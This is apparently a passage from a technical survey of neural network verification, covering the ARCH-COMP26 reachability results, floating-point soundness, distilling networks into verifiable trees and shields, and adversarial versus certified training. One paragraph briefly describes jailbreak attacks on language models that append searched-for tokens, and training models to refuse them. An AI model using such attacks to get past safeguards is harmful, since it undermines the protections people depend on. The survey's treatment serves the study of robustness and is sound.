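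*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 benchmarks of this kind. The controllers were small, with at most five hidden layers and fewer than a thousand neurons in total. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the physical system with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses CROWN and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, combines CROWN with fast methods for bounding the system's motion.

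CORA took less than ten seconds on 19 of its 23 test cases. The table shows some easy and difficult ones. "Open" means the tool reached no verdict on the full problem, and a dash means it has no reported result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Drive a simple vehicle to a target | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s | – |
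| Double pendulum, less robust controller | open | 67 s | 825 s | – |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | open | – |
| Balance a pole on a cart | open | open | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | open | – | open | – |

The quadrotor is the most impressive success. Its state has 12 variables, and its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds. The task is to prove that the quadrotor settles at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, or 50 control steps. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which first divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes, took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range of six variables from ±0.4 to ±0.004.

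But CORA could not settle the double pendulum case, which the other two tools proved by dividing the set of starting states. The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 seconds over a ten-second run, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA could prove that task only with the starting range cut to 40% of its width in each dimension, and even then it took 227 seconds.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit that falls as they get closer. Simulations met the limit throughout the 40 seconds, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", as its developers put it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. That can't be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft obeys the same limit for half the range of starting velocities. The margin is also very small at the start. In the nearest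 and fastest starting state, the speed is about 0.396 and the limit about 0.403, so even a slight overestimate makes the proof fail. Halving the starting velocities makes the margin much wider.

A proof also depends on the model of the system. The tools CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a controller for a single pendulum works if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The same controller fails if updates are continuous, as the tool immrax assumes. In an aircraft benchmark, the specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools examined only fixed strategies, such as always choosing the middle acceleration. For one initial climb rate, the aircraft was safe under that strategy but not when the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the two aircraft closer together.

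Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

Most verification methods model networks using exact real numbers, but computers round, so a verified network can behave differently on the machine that runs it. Jia and Rinard raised this problem in 2021, and Szász and colleagues returned to it in 2025.

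The step function relu(x) − relu(x − 1) is a simple example. In exact arithmetic, it never exceeds 1. In float32, however, the network outputs 2 at x = 16,777,218, because x − 1 has no exact float32 form and rounds down to 16,777,216. With 64-bit numbers, it outputs 1. A correct proof that the function's output is at most 1 in exact arithmetic therefore doesn't hold for the float32 network.

This problem arose in the 2025 competition, where some inputs violated a specification on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, with no tolerance and with a tolerance of one millionth. The number of answers they counted as wrong rose from 62 to 495 with the tolerance, most of them from SobolBox. The tolerance in effect changed the question, because an input that came close to violating the specification now counted as a violation, and any tool that had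 declared the network safe was marked wrong.

In 2026 the organisers checked each reported input against the original limits and ran the network with one fixed version of the software. A tool received full points if the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, but such a near miss could not count against other tools. This makes the scoring reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show what another machine would compute in borderline cases.

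Verifiers can also include rounding in their bounds, as PyRAT's developers say it does when it runs on a CPU. Another option is to require a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error, but this doesn't help when the network's true output lies almost exactly on the limit. A third is to prove that the network's arithmetic is exact, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did for networks with written weights.

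Ordinary software bugs are a separate risk. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although both tools' methods are sound in theory. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, on SoundnessBench. A newcomer, Agate, had 955, which its developer blames partly on a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network on the reported input. A claim of safety comes with no such evidence, so users have to trust the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future competitions to require, for every claim of safety, a written proof that a separate program could check.

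## Is a program easier to verify than a network?

A decision tree divides its inputs into a fixed number of regions and applies one simple rule in each. A verifier can check these regions one at a time with exact calculations, whereas it often has to use loose bounds for a neural network.

### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Suppose x measures how far a machine has drifted from its target. Left alone, the drift grows by 20% at every step. A controller applies a correction u, and an unpredictable disturbance w between −0.3 and 0.3 also pushes the machine:

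`next x = 1.2*x + u + w`

The controller is a tree with three leaves:

```
if x < -1:    u = 1
elif x > 1:   u = -1
else:         u = 0
```

The specification is that if x starts between −2 and 2, it stays there. Each leaf needs one short calculation:

| Leaf | x now | 1.2x + u | Next x, with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | −2 to −1 | −1.4 to −0.2 | −1.7 to 0.1 |
| u = 0 | −1 to 1 | −1.2 to 1.2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
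| u = −1 | 1 to 2 | 0.2 to 1.4 | −0.1 to 1.7 |

No leaf moves x out of the range from −2 to 2 in one step, so x never leaves it. The range is an inductive invariant, which is a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, and that the system cannot leave.

If the tree switched at −1.5 and 1.5 instead, the middle leaf would fail, because 1.2 × 1.5 + 0.3 is 2.1. The failed check gives a counterexample (x = 1.5, w = 0.3) and shows which leaf to change. With more variables, each leaf becomes a set of inequalities, and an SMT solver searches for a state that satisfies them but violates the specification. If no leaf has such a state, the specification holds.

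The proof was short because the safe range happened to be an invariant. Without an invariant, a verifier has to follow the tree step by step, and each step may use any of the three leaves. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of leaves over ten steps and about 10⁹⁵ over 200. Most of these sequences can't occur, but the verifier has to prove that. The number of paths through a loop in a program grows in the same way.

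### VIPER: imitation that weights costly mistakes

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled networks into trees small enough to verify. Their method, VIPER, collects data as DAgger does, by asking the teacher what to do in states that the student reaches. DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. VIPER gives each state a weight:

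`weight = value of the teacher's action - value of the worst action`

The value of an action is the total reward the agent receives if it takes that action and then follows the teacher. Suppose a pole on a cart is nearly upright, and pushing the cart left is worth 100 while pushing it right is worth 99. The weight of this state is the difference, 1. If the pole is about to fall, and the better push is worth 100 but the other only 20, the weight is 80. VIPER samples training states in proportion to their weights, so the second state appears 80 times as often as the first. A standard algorithm then fits a tree to the sample.

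Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a corridor. A side door near the left end leads to the largest prize, and a slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the door, but earns nothing. A student that always walks right earns nearly the full prize, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere. VIPER's weights favour the student that walks right, whereas counting disagreements would favour the one that walks left.

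The weights also improve DAgger's bound, which can grow with the square of the number of steps when a single mistake loses a lot of reward. With the weights, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the student is accurate where mistakes lose the most reward. The proof assumes that the student's training error is convex, which is not true for trees, so it motivates VIPER but does not guarantee the bound for it.

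VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger on Atari Pong. For a perfect score of 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves) and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger needed 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still don't give the best performance possible for their size. Trees also have to be bigger for harder tasks. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

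### What the first proofs covered

| Task | Tree | What Bastani and colleagues proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | The player never loses, after a repair | under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, keeping the pole up | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, returning to upright | 3 nodes | It returns from any state within 0.03 of the target | 3.9 s |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small input changes don't alter the action at five sampled states | under 3 s per state |

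Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. Its physics is linear between bounces, so Bastani and colleagues could write up to 40 steps of play as one logical formula and use the solver Z3 to search for cases where the paddle misses the ball. The decision tree controlling the paddle had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. Adding one condition at the top of the tree fixed this, as did lengthening the paddle slightly, and Z3 proved each repaired version correct. This is the strongest of the four results because the verification covers a whole game and revealed a fault that testing had missed.

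The cart-pole proofs are narrower. Both use approximations of the physics, linear in the ten-step proof and polynomial in the other. For Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of the game, so they could not prove anything about winning. They instead measured how far the inputs could move before the tree changed its action.

They also timed Reluplex, an early network verifier, on the same five Pong states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. This is much slower than verifying the tree, but the network was not the one that the tree imitated, and network verifiers have become much faster since 2018. Kohler and colleagues also argue that the running times are not comparable because the software for trees differs so much from the software for networks.

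### From ten steps to two hundred

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show that proving a controller safe for ten steps does not guarantee its safety over a longer run. They picked three cart-pole trees made with VIPER and three trained directly by reinforcement learning, all with nearly perfect scores. Their verifier proved all six safe for ten steps and none for 200. Two of the VIPER trees do fail before step 200. One fails from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the failure.

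The verifier represents the reachable states as boxes. At each step it cuts every box along the tree's thresholds, which is exact, and then computes where each piece goes, rounding slightly outwards. It drops any piece that lies inside another with the same action, but the number of pieces still grows.

When a proof fails, VESPA traces the unsafe boxes back to earlier states and trains the tree further from there. On cart-pole this raised the average number of proven steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, while the same loop without counterexamples reached at least 85.2. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, and no run reached 200 steps. The trees' average score on the original task also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

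König and colleagues got much better results on MountainCarContinuous, a version of the hill-climbing task with continuous actions. It has two state variables, compared with cart-pole's four. In 53 of 60 runs, they ended with a tree that provably drives the car to the top within 200 steps from every starting position. Without the counterexamples, 46 runs produced one.

### A verified program that overrides the network

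An engineer may want to keep the network because it performs better than any program that a solver can verify. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) lets the network choose actions and uses a verified program as a shield. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state. If that state lies inside the program's invariant, the network's action goes ahead, and otherwise the program chooses the action.

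The three-leaf tree could serve as such a shield. When x = 1.5 and the network proposes u = −0.4, x would move to between 1.1 and 1.7, so the shield allows the action. If the network proposes u = 0.4, x could reach 2.5, so the shield uses the tree's action, u = −1, instead. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the network's weights.

To build a shield, Zhu and colleagues first search for a linear formula that imitates the network and avoids unsafe states in simulation. For a pendulum, one such formula was −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity. A solver then looks for a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

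```
E > 0   in every unsafe state
E <= 0  in every starting state
E never increases from one step to the next
```

The states where E is at most 0 then form an invariant. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the method tries a smaller set of starting states. It adds more formulas until the invariants cover all the original starting states. The result is a short program of the form "if E1 ≤ 0, use formula 1; otherwise, if E2 ≤ 0, use formula 2".

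Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control systems, each for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The networks broke the safety rule in eight of the systems, and the shields prevented every violation. The table shows some of the harder cases. Its last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settled.

| System | Unsafe runs without the shield | Overrides with it | Time to build the shield | Shielded network | Program alone |
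|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 1,107 s | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 998 s | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 185 s | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 1,217 s | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 618 s | 694 | 1,135 |

The program alone was slower to settle in all 15 systems, so keeping the network was worthwhile. The shield usually added less than 10% to the running time. On the oscillator it added 21%, and about a quarter of its overrides were unnecessary.

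Choosing the form of the invariant takes some skill. The solver found no proof for the pendulum within two hours with polynomials of degree 2. Polynomials of degree 8 worked for the pendulum but were too slow for the eight-car platoon, which has 16 variables.

### Keeping exploration safe during training

A shield built after training can't prevent crashes during training, when the network is still trying out actions. A fixed shield from the start can, but it may forbid useful actions that a better shield would allow. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, update the shield as the network learns. Their system, REVEL, adapts the alternating steps of PROPEL:

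1. Start with a simple hand-made shield and its invariant, and train a network to imitate it.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning. The shield steps in whenever the worst possible next state would lie outside the invariant.
3. Find a new shield that imitates the improved policy, made of linear rules for different regions, and prove it safe. Then return to step 1 with this shield.

REVEL never has to verify the network. This is an advantage because the network verifiers of the time could not check any of these networks within half an hour. Verifying the shields was still slow. On eight of the ten test problems, updating them took 87% of the training time on average, and on one problem it took seven hours.

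Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, a standard training method, and CPO, which is designed to limit safety violations but does not guarantee that it will. DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rule during training on eight of the ten problems, and CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run on the pendulum problem. REVEL is safe by construction if its model of the environment is correct. It performed at least as well as DDPG on seven problems and better than a fixed shield on four.

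### Logic gate networks and the SAT solver

Logic gate networks need no distillation, because the trained circuit is already a Boolean formula. Kresse and colleagues used this formula to check properties that compare two inputs. In their main tests, global fairness means that changing a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity never changes a sufficiently confident prediction. Global robustness requires the same for small changes to the numerical attributes. Both properties cover every possible person, whereas the local robustness tasks in verification competitions cover small changes to one given input.

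The confidence of a prediction is the winning class's share of all the output gates that are on. If 60 gates are on for one class and 20 for the other, it is 0.75. To test fairness above a threshold k, the solver receives two copies of the circuit and looks for inputs x and y such that:

```
x and y differ only in the sensitive attribute
the confidence for x is above k
the two copies predict different classes
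```

If no such pair exists, the network is fair above k. Kresse and colleagues repeated the test with different thresholds to find the lowest one above which the network is fair.

They trained circuits with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each on five data sets about credit, income (two versions), law school and re-arrest. Within an eight-hour limit, the solver found the fairness threshold for every circuit on four of the data sets. On the fifth, German Credit, it generally ran out of time on circuits with more than 100 gates per layer. For gender, it found the threshold for only one of the circuits with 150 gates per layer (just 450 in total).

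German Credit has 16 input features, while the other data sets have seven to nine, and Kresse and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs affects solving time. On the two-class income data, enlarging the output layer also slowed the solver a great deal, probably because the confidence can then take many more values, while enlarging the earlier layers barely slowed it. So readable gates don't guarantee a quick proof, even in circuits that would fit on a few pages.

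A proof can also succeed but apply to no inputs. For some robustness tests on the income data, the lowest threshold that allowed a proof was so high that no input reached it. Kresse and colleagues checked for this, which earlier work on ordinary networks had not always done.

Ordinary networks with similar accuracy seem harder to verify. Kresse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Biswas and Rajan in which a direct SMT encoding reached an answer for only one network within three days. A 2024 study by Athavale and colleagues reported times under a minute for most of its networks, but Kresse and colleagues sometimes needed minutes when they tried to reproduce those times. The encodings and properties differ, so these figures only roughly indicate the gap.

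### What a proof about a distilled program covers

A proof about the program covers the system in use if the program replaces the network, but not if the network still runs by itself, because the two may disagree in a state that matters. The network also doesn't necessarily share the program's failures. The toy Pong tree missed the ball in a case where the network behind it did not, though the network may have had other faults.

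Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, calculated how much a proof about a tree says about its network. They distilled networks that steer a team of drones on a grid into trees with about 1,800 tests each. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions, and a model checker put the risk of a collision among five drones at 0.3% over 200 steps. If any disagreement might cause a collision, the network's risk is at most:

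```
tree's risk + steps * share of decisions that differ
= 0.003 + 200 * 0.021
= 4.2
```

A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing a risk below 1% would require the tree and the network to differ on at most about one decision in 29,000, but they differed on one in 48. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks and found a collision risk of 0.2%, which is good evidence but comes from testing rather than proof. The figure for the trees isn't a strict bound either, because the model checker relied on estimates from simulations of how neighbouring drones behave. Checking also slowed sharply as drones were added, taking 52 minutes for five and almost four hours for seven.

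A shield solves the transfer problem, but it depends on a model of the environment. Zhu and colleagues model the physics in steps of 0.01 seconds, using an approximation that can be poor for strongly nonlinear systems. Anderson and colleagues build worst-case models by hand and keep them fixed during training. If the real machine behaves worse than the model allows for, the invariant no longer guarantees safety.

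The specification can also leave out something important. The first cart-pole network that Bastani and colleagues distilled kept the pole from falling, as did the tree distilled from it, but neither reliably brought the pole back to upright because the reward did not require this. A proof that the pole stays up would be correct but would not reveal the problem.

### Trees and networks on the same task

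The fairest comparison would give both kinds of model to the same solver. Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, show how to do this by expressing trees and ReLU networks as the same kind of optimisation problem. In their main application, a learned model uses a patient's features to predict the probabilities of moving between states of health. The verifier then finds the worst possible outcome, such as the highest expected cost of treatment, over every patient in a group.

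Trees should have the advantage there because they have fewer cases to check. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, while a network with 40 ReLU units allows up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, about a trillion. However, Maaz and Chan use a general-purpose solver, and specialised verifiers handle far larger networks on other tasks. The choice of network verifier also matters. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) found that bound-propagation methods consistently beat exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

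Over many steps, the advantage of trees is less clear. König and colleagues ran out of memory on cart-pole trees after roughly 90 steps. The tool CORA verified the pole-balancing network in the previous section for a full run of 500 steps, though only from a reduced range of starting states. The two tasks have different starting states and goals, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest a weakness of trees. A tree switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right, so every set of states that straddles a threshold must be split into two pieces. If a network varies its force smoothly, the set can stay in one piece, but the bound is looser. A tree is therefore easier to check for a single decision, while a proof about a long run depends more on finding an invariant or keeping the number of pieces small.

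## What does adversarial training achieve by comparison?

Adversarial training changes what a network learns from but not its structure. It defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs that look almost the same as ordinary ones but make a network give a wrong answer. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers with such defences, includes an ordinary network for comparison, which classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. When an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range, the network classifies none of them correctly.

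### Training on the worst small change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as two nested problems:

```
minimise over the weights:
    average over examples (x, y) of
        maximum over d in S of loss(weights, x + d, y)
```

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. S usually contains every change d whose entries all lie between −e and e, and researchers call the resulting set of inputs a ball around x. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change, and the outer problem is to choose weights that withstand it.

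For a linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, the inner problem has an exact answer. The margin is positive when the classifier is right:

`margin = y * (w1*x1 + ... + wn*xn + b)`

Moving input i by e in the harmful direction lowers the margin by e × |wi|, whatever happens to the other inputs. The worst attack moves every input this way, so the margin falls by e × (|w1| + ... + |wn|). With weights of 3, −2 and 0.5, the sum is 5.5. An example with a margin of 1.5 is still classified correctly at e = 0.2, where the margin falls to 0.4, but not at e = 0.3, where it falls to −0.15.

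Tiny changes can do so much damage because their effects add up in this sum. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, the worst change of 8/255 per value lowers the margin by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the margin by only 0.017, so testing with random noise would miss the problem.

A deep network has no such simple formula, so Mądry and colleagues search for the worst change with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the ball and takes small steps that increase the loss. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside it. The network then trains on the point where PGD ends up. With ten PGD steps per image, each training update takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

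PGD can miss the input with the highest loss. Suppose a network is a single unit, relu(x − 0.9), where x can be anything from −1 to 1 and any output above zero is an error. The errors all lie above x = 0.9. Everywhere else the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move, so 19 out of 20 random starts find no error. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and reached similar losses nearly every time. They concluded that points with much higher loss are hard to find with gradients, but acknowledged that isolated ones may exist.

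### Accuracy under the attacks people have tried

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score when someone finds a stronger attack. Its list is missing a strong result from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which trained a large transformer on a mixture of real and synthetic images. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network classifies correctly, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value.

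| Network | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| First on RobustBench, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The 2024 network, which trained on 300 million synthetic images, was still first in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best network on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary images and 42.66% of images under attack.

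The figures in the last column are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. One network on RobustBench scored 75.28% with AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a more suitable attack cut this to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Wu and colleagues' score comes from AutoAttack alone, so it could fall too. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% without adversarial training, but its model's outputs are partly random and it used a different version of the attack, so the figures are not directly comparable.

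*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ordinary accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of ordinarily trained ones. Where Bunzel had figures for exactly the same architecture, the robust networks' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the gap was 8.5 points with changes of up to 4/255. Wu and colleagues' transformer beats the ordinary network in the table, but the ordinary network has a different architecture and was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%.

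More training data reduces the loss in accuracy. When Wu and colleagues made 90% of a smaller transformer's training images synthetic, its accuracy rose from 77% to 94% on ordinary images and from 57% to 74% under PGD attack. Accuracy under attack may have a limit, though. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which it levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

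### Changes outside the ball

Networks trained on PGD attacks mainly resist the kinds of attack they trained on, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The small pixel changes used in this training also exclude many changes that a person would consider harmless. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that shifting an image's hue and saturation without changing its brightness can cut an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

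Adversarial training also does little for extrapolation. The faulty network with the weight of 0.99 first goes wrong at f1 = 14. Training on worst-case changes of up to 1 to states between 0 and 10 would never take f1 beyond 11, so it could not expose the fault.

Developers of language models use human testers or automated searches to find prompts that make a model break its rules, then train the model to refuse them. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so it is hard to define a small change to a prompt, and there is no obvious counterpart to 8/255. There are also far too many prompts to check. An attack that appends 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings. Training on the endings that worked can make similar attacks fail, but it doesn't prove anything about how the model responds to the rest.

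### Training on a proved bound

Certified training replaces the attack with a bound from a verifier. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how the two relate:

`loss at the attack's point <= true worst loss <= loss from the proved bound`

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, which can be small even when the true worst loss is large, whereas certified training lowers the right-hand side. If the proved bound shows that the correct class always has the highest score, no change in the ball can make the network misclassify that image.

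The best methods use interval arithmetic, despite its loose bounds. In the first layer, each unit's weighted sum can move up or down by up to e times the sum of its absolute weights, as in the linear classifier. Training pushes the weights towards values that keep the intervals narrow, which also makes the finished network easier to verify.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned several training methods on CIFAR-10 and verified the resulting networks with α,β-CROWN. IBP, the oldest method in the table, combines the interval bound with the loss on ordinary images. MTL-IBP combines the same bound with the loss on images perturbed by an attack. SABR computes intervals only for a smaller region around the point that the attack finds. Its training loss is therefore not a true bound on the worst-case loss, and the verifier has to prove robustness after training.

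| Largest change | Method | Correct on ordinary images | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 56.06% | 34.26% |

At 8/255, these networks misclassify almost half of the ordinary images, and the newer methods prove no more than IBP. These results are slightly inflated because the researchers tuned on the test images, as is common in the field. When they tuned on separate images, the results were worse. The gap to the leaderboard is partly due to the method, but the top networks there are also much larger and train on many millions of synthetic images.

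In return, certified training removes most of the uncertainty about attacks. RobustBench includes a certified network from 2020 that classifies 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 32.64% under the attacks tested, and a proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so no future attack can lower its score by more than another 0.4 points. For the top-ranked network, RobustBench lists a score under attack but no proven minimum.

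Another approach limits how sensitive the network can be to changes in its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning here that the gap between two classes' scores can change by at most L times the size of the change to the input. If the winning class leads by m, no change smaller than m/L can alter the answer, so a proof requires running the network only once. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters. It lists an earlier network that classifies 73.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, with proofs for 64.8%, but those proofs cover only changes with a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of up to 36/255. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives a length of about 111/255, so these results are not comparable with those in the table.

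### An easier controller to verify

The navigation task in the 2026 competition for control systems shows how training and reachability analysis can work together. A robot starts near (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle, and has to be close to (0, 0) after six seconds. Sasaki and colleagues provide two controllers with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on sets of states instead of single points. Sasaki and colleagues call the second method adversarial training, but it is closer to certified training because it uses sets instead of an attack.

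| Tool | Ordinary controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no reported result | 32.6 s |

CORA could verify the ordinary controller only by repeatedly splitting the set of states. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and 25 for the other. The result for immrax again assumes continuous updates, but the benchmark specifies an update every 0.2 seconds.

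Set-based training probably helps because overestimates build up more slowly when a network keeps its output sets small. CORA's large gain may partly reflect a good match between tool and training, because CORA can itself train robust networks by passing sets through them, according to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 verification competition. The comparison covers only one pair of controllers and measures how long they took to verify, not how well they drive.

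A robust controller can still behave incorrectly. In the double-pendulum benchmark, three tools found that the controller Sasaki and colleagues call "more robust" violates its specification. The "less robust" controller met its own, looser specification.

### Do programs resist small changes?

Programs have adversarial examples too, because any rule that gives different answers for different inputs has to change its answer at some boundary. The rule from the worked example takes action a in state (3, 2) and action b in state (2.99, 2). This change is correct if 3 is the intended threshold, but it can be a mistake if a learner picked the threshold from data or a sensor reads slightly low.

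For a single decision tree, it is easy to calculate exactly how much the inputs must change to alter its answer. At (3.4, 2.1), the rule keeps choosing action a unless f1 falls by more than 0.4 or f2 by more than 0.1, so it withstands any change of up to 0.1 in both inputs. For a larger tree, one can calculate the smallest change that reaches each leaf with a different answer, then take the smallest of these. This both finds the best possible attack and proves that no smaller change works. That is why Bastani and colleagues could measure the robustness of their Pong tree so quickly.

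Attacks that rely on gradients fail on trees, because a tree's output is constant between thresholds. This can make a model seem more robust than it is. RobustBench includes a network whose output jumps in a similar way, because each layer keeps only its largest activations. Its accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% under a combination of one gradient attack and 30 restarts of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

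The idea behind adversarial training also works for choosing thresholds. Suppose the training examples for action b have values up to 1.2 and those for action a start at 2.0. Thresholds of 1.25 and 1.6 both separate them perfectly. But if an attacker can move a value by 0.3, the example at 1.2 can cross 1.25 but not 1.6. A learner that counts worst-case errors would therefore choose 1.6. For a single split, it can count those errors exactly.

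These advantages shrink when many trees are combined. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, as many as the on-off combinations of the units in an ACAS Xu network, although most cannot occur. Verifying combined trees is also hard in the worst case. A small tree can check one clause of a 3-SAT problem, so with one tree per clause, deciding whether an attacker can find an input that satisfies every tree means solving 3-SAT. Logic gate networks are hard to verify for the same reason, which is why Kresse and colleagues needed a SAT solver to prove global robustness.

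## Can the approach reach large language models?

Most of the programs described so far are short and take named inputs. The TORCS steering rule uses one sensor, and the branching rules for integer programmes use measurements from a set of 91 that people defined. A large language model works on raw text, and nobody has written a short program that summarises an article or recognises a dangerous request.

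Many properties people want from large language models also lack a formal specification. A solver can check "never take action a when f2 is below 2", but not "the summary is faithful to the article". *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that semantic properties like this typically have no analytical form, so formal verification often cannot handle them. Most attempts to apply programs and proofs to transformers have therefore used small models and tasks with well-defined answers.

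### A programming language for transformers

A transformer processes a list of tokens in layers. In each layer, attention heads let every position gather information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language with operations that match these parts. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, explain the two central ones. `select` compares every position with every other and records the results as zeros and ones, and `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions. For example, comparing the letters of "abbc" for equality gives this table:

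| | a | b | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding up each row gives 1, 2, 2 and 1, which is how often each letter occurs.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. This is useful for making test networks whose algorithm is known in advance. However, there is no clear way to turn an arbitrary transformer into a RASP program.

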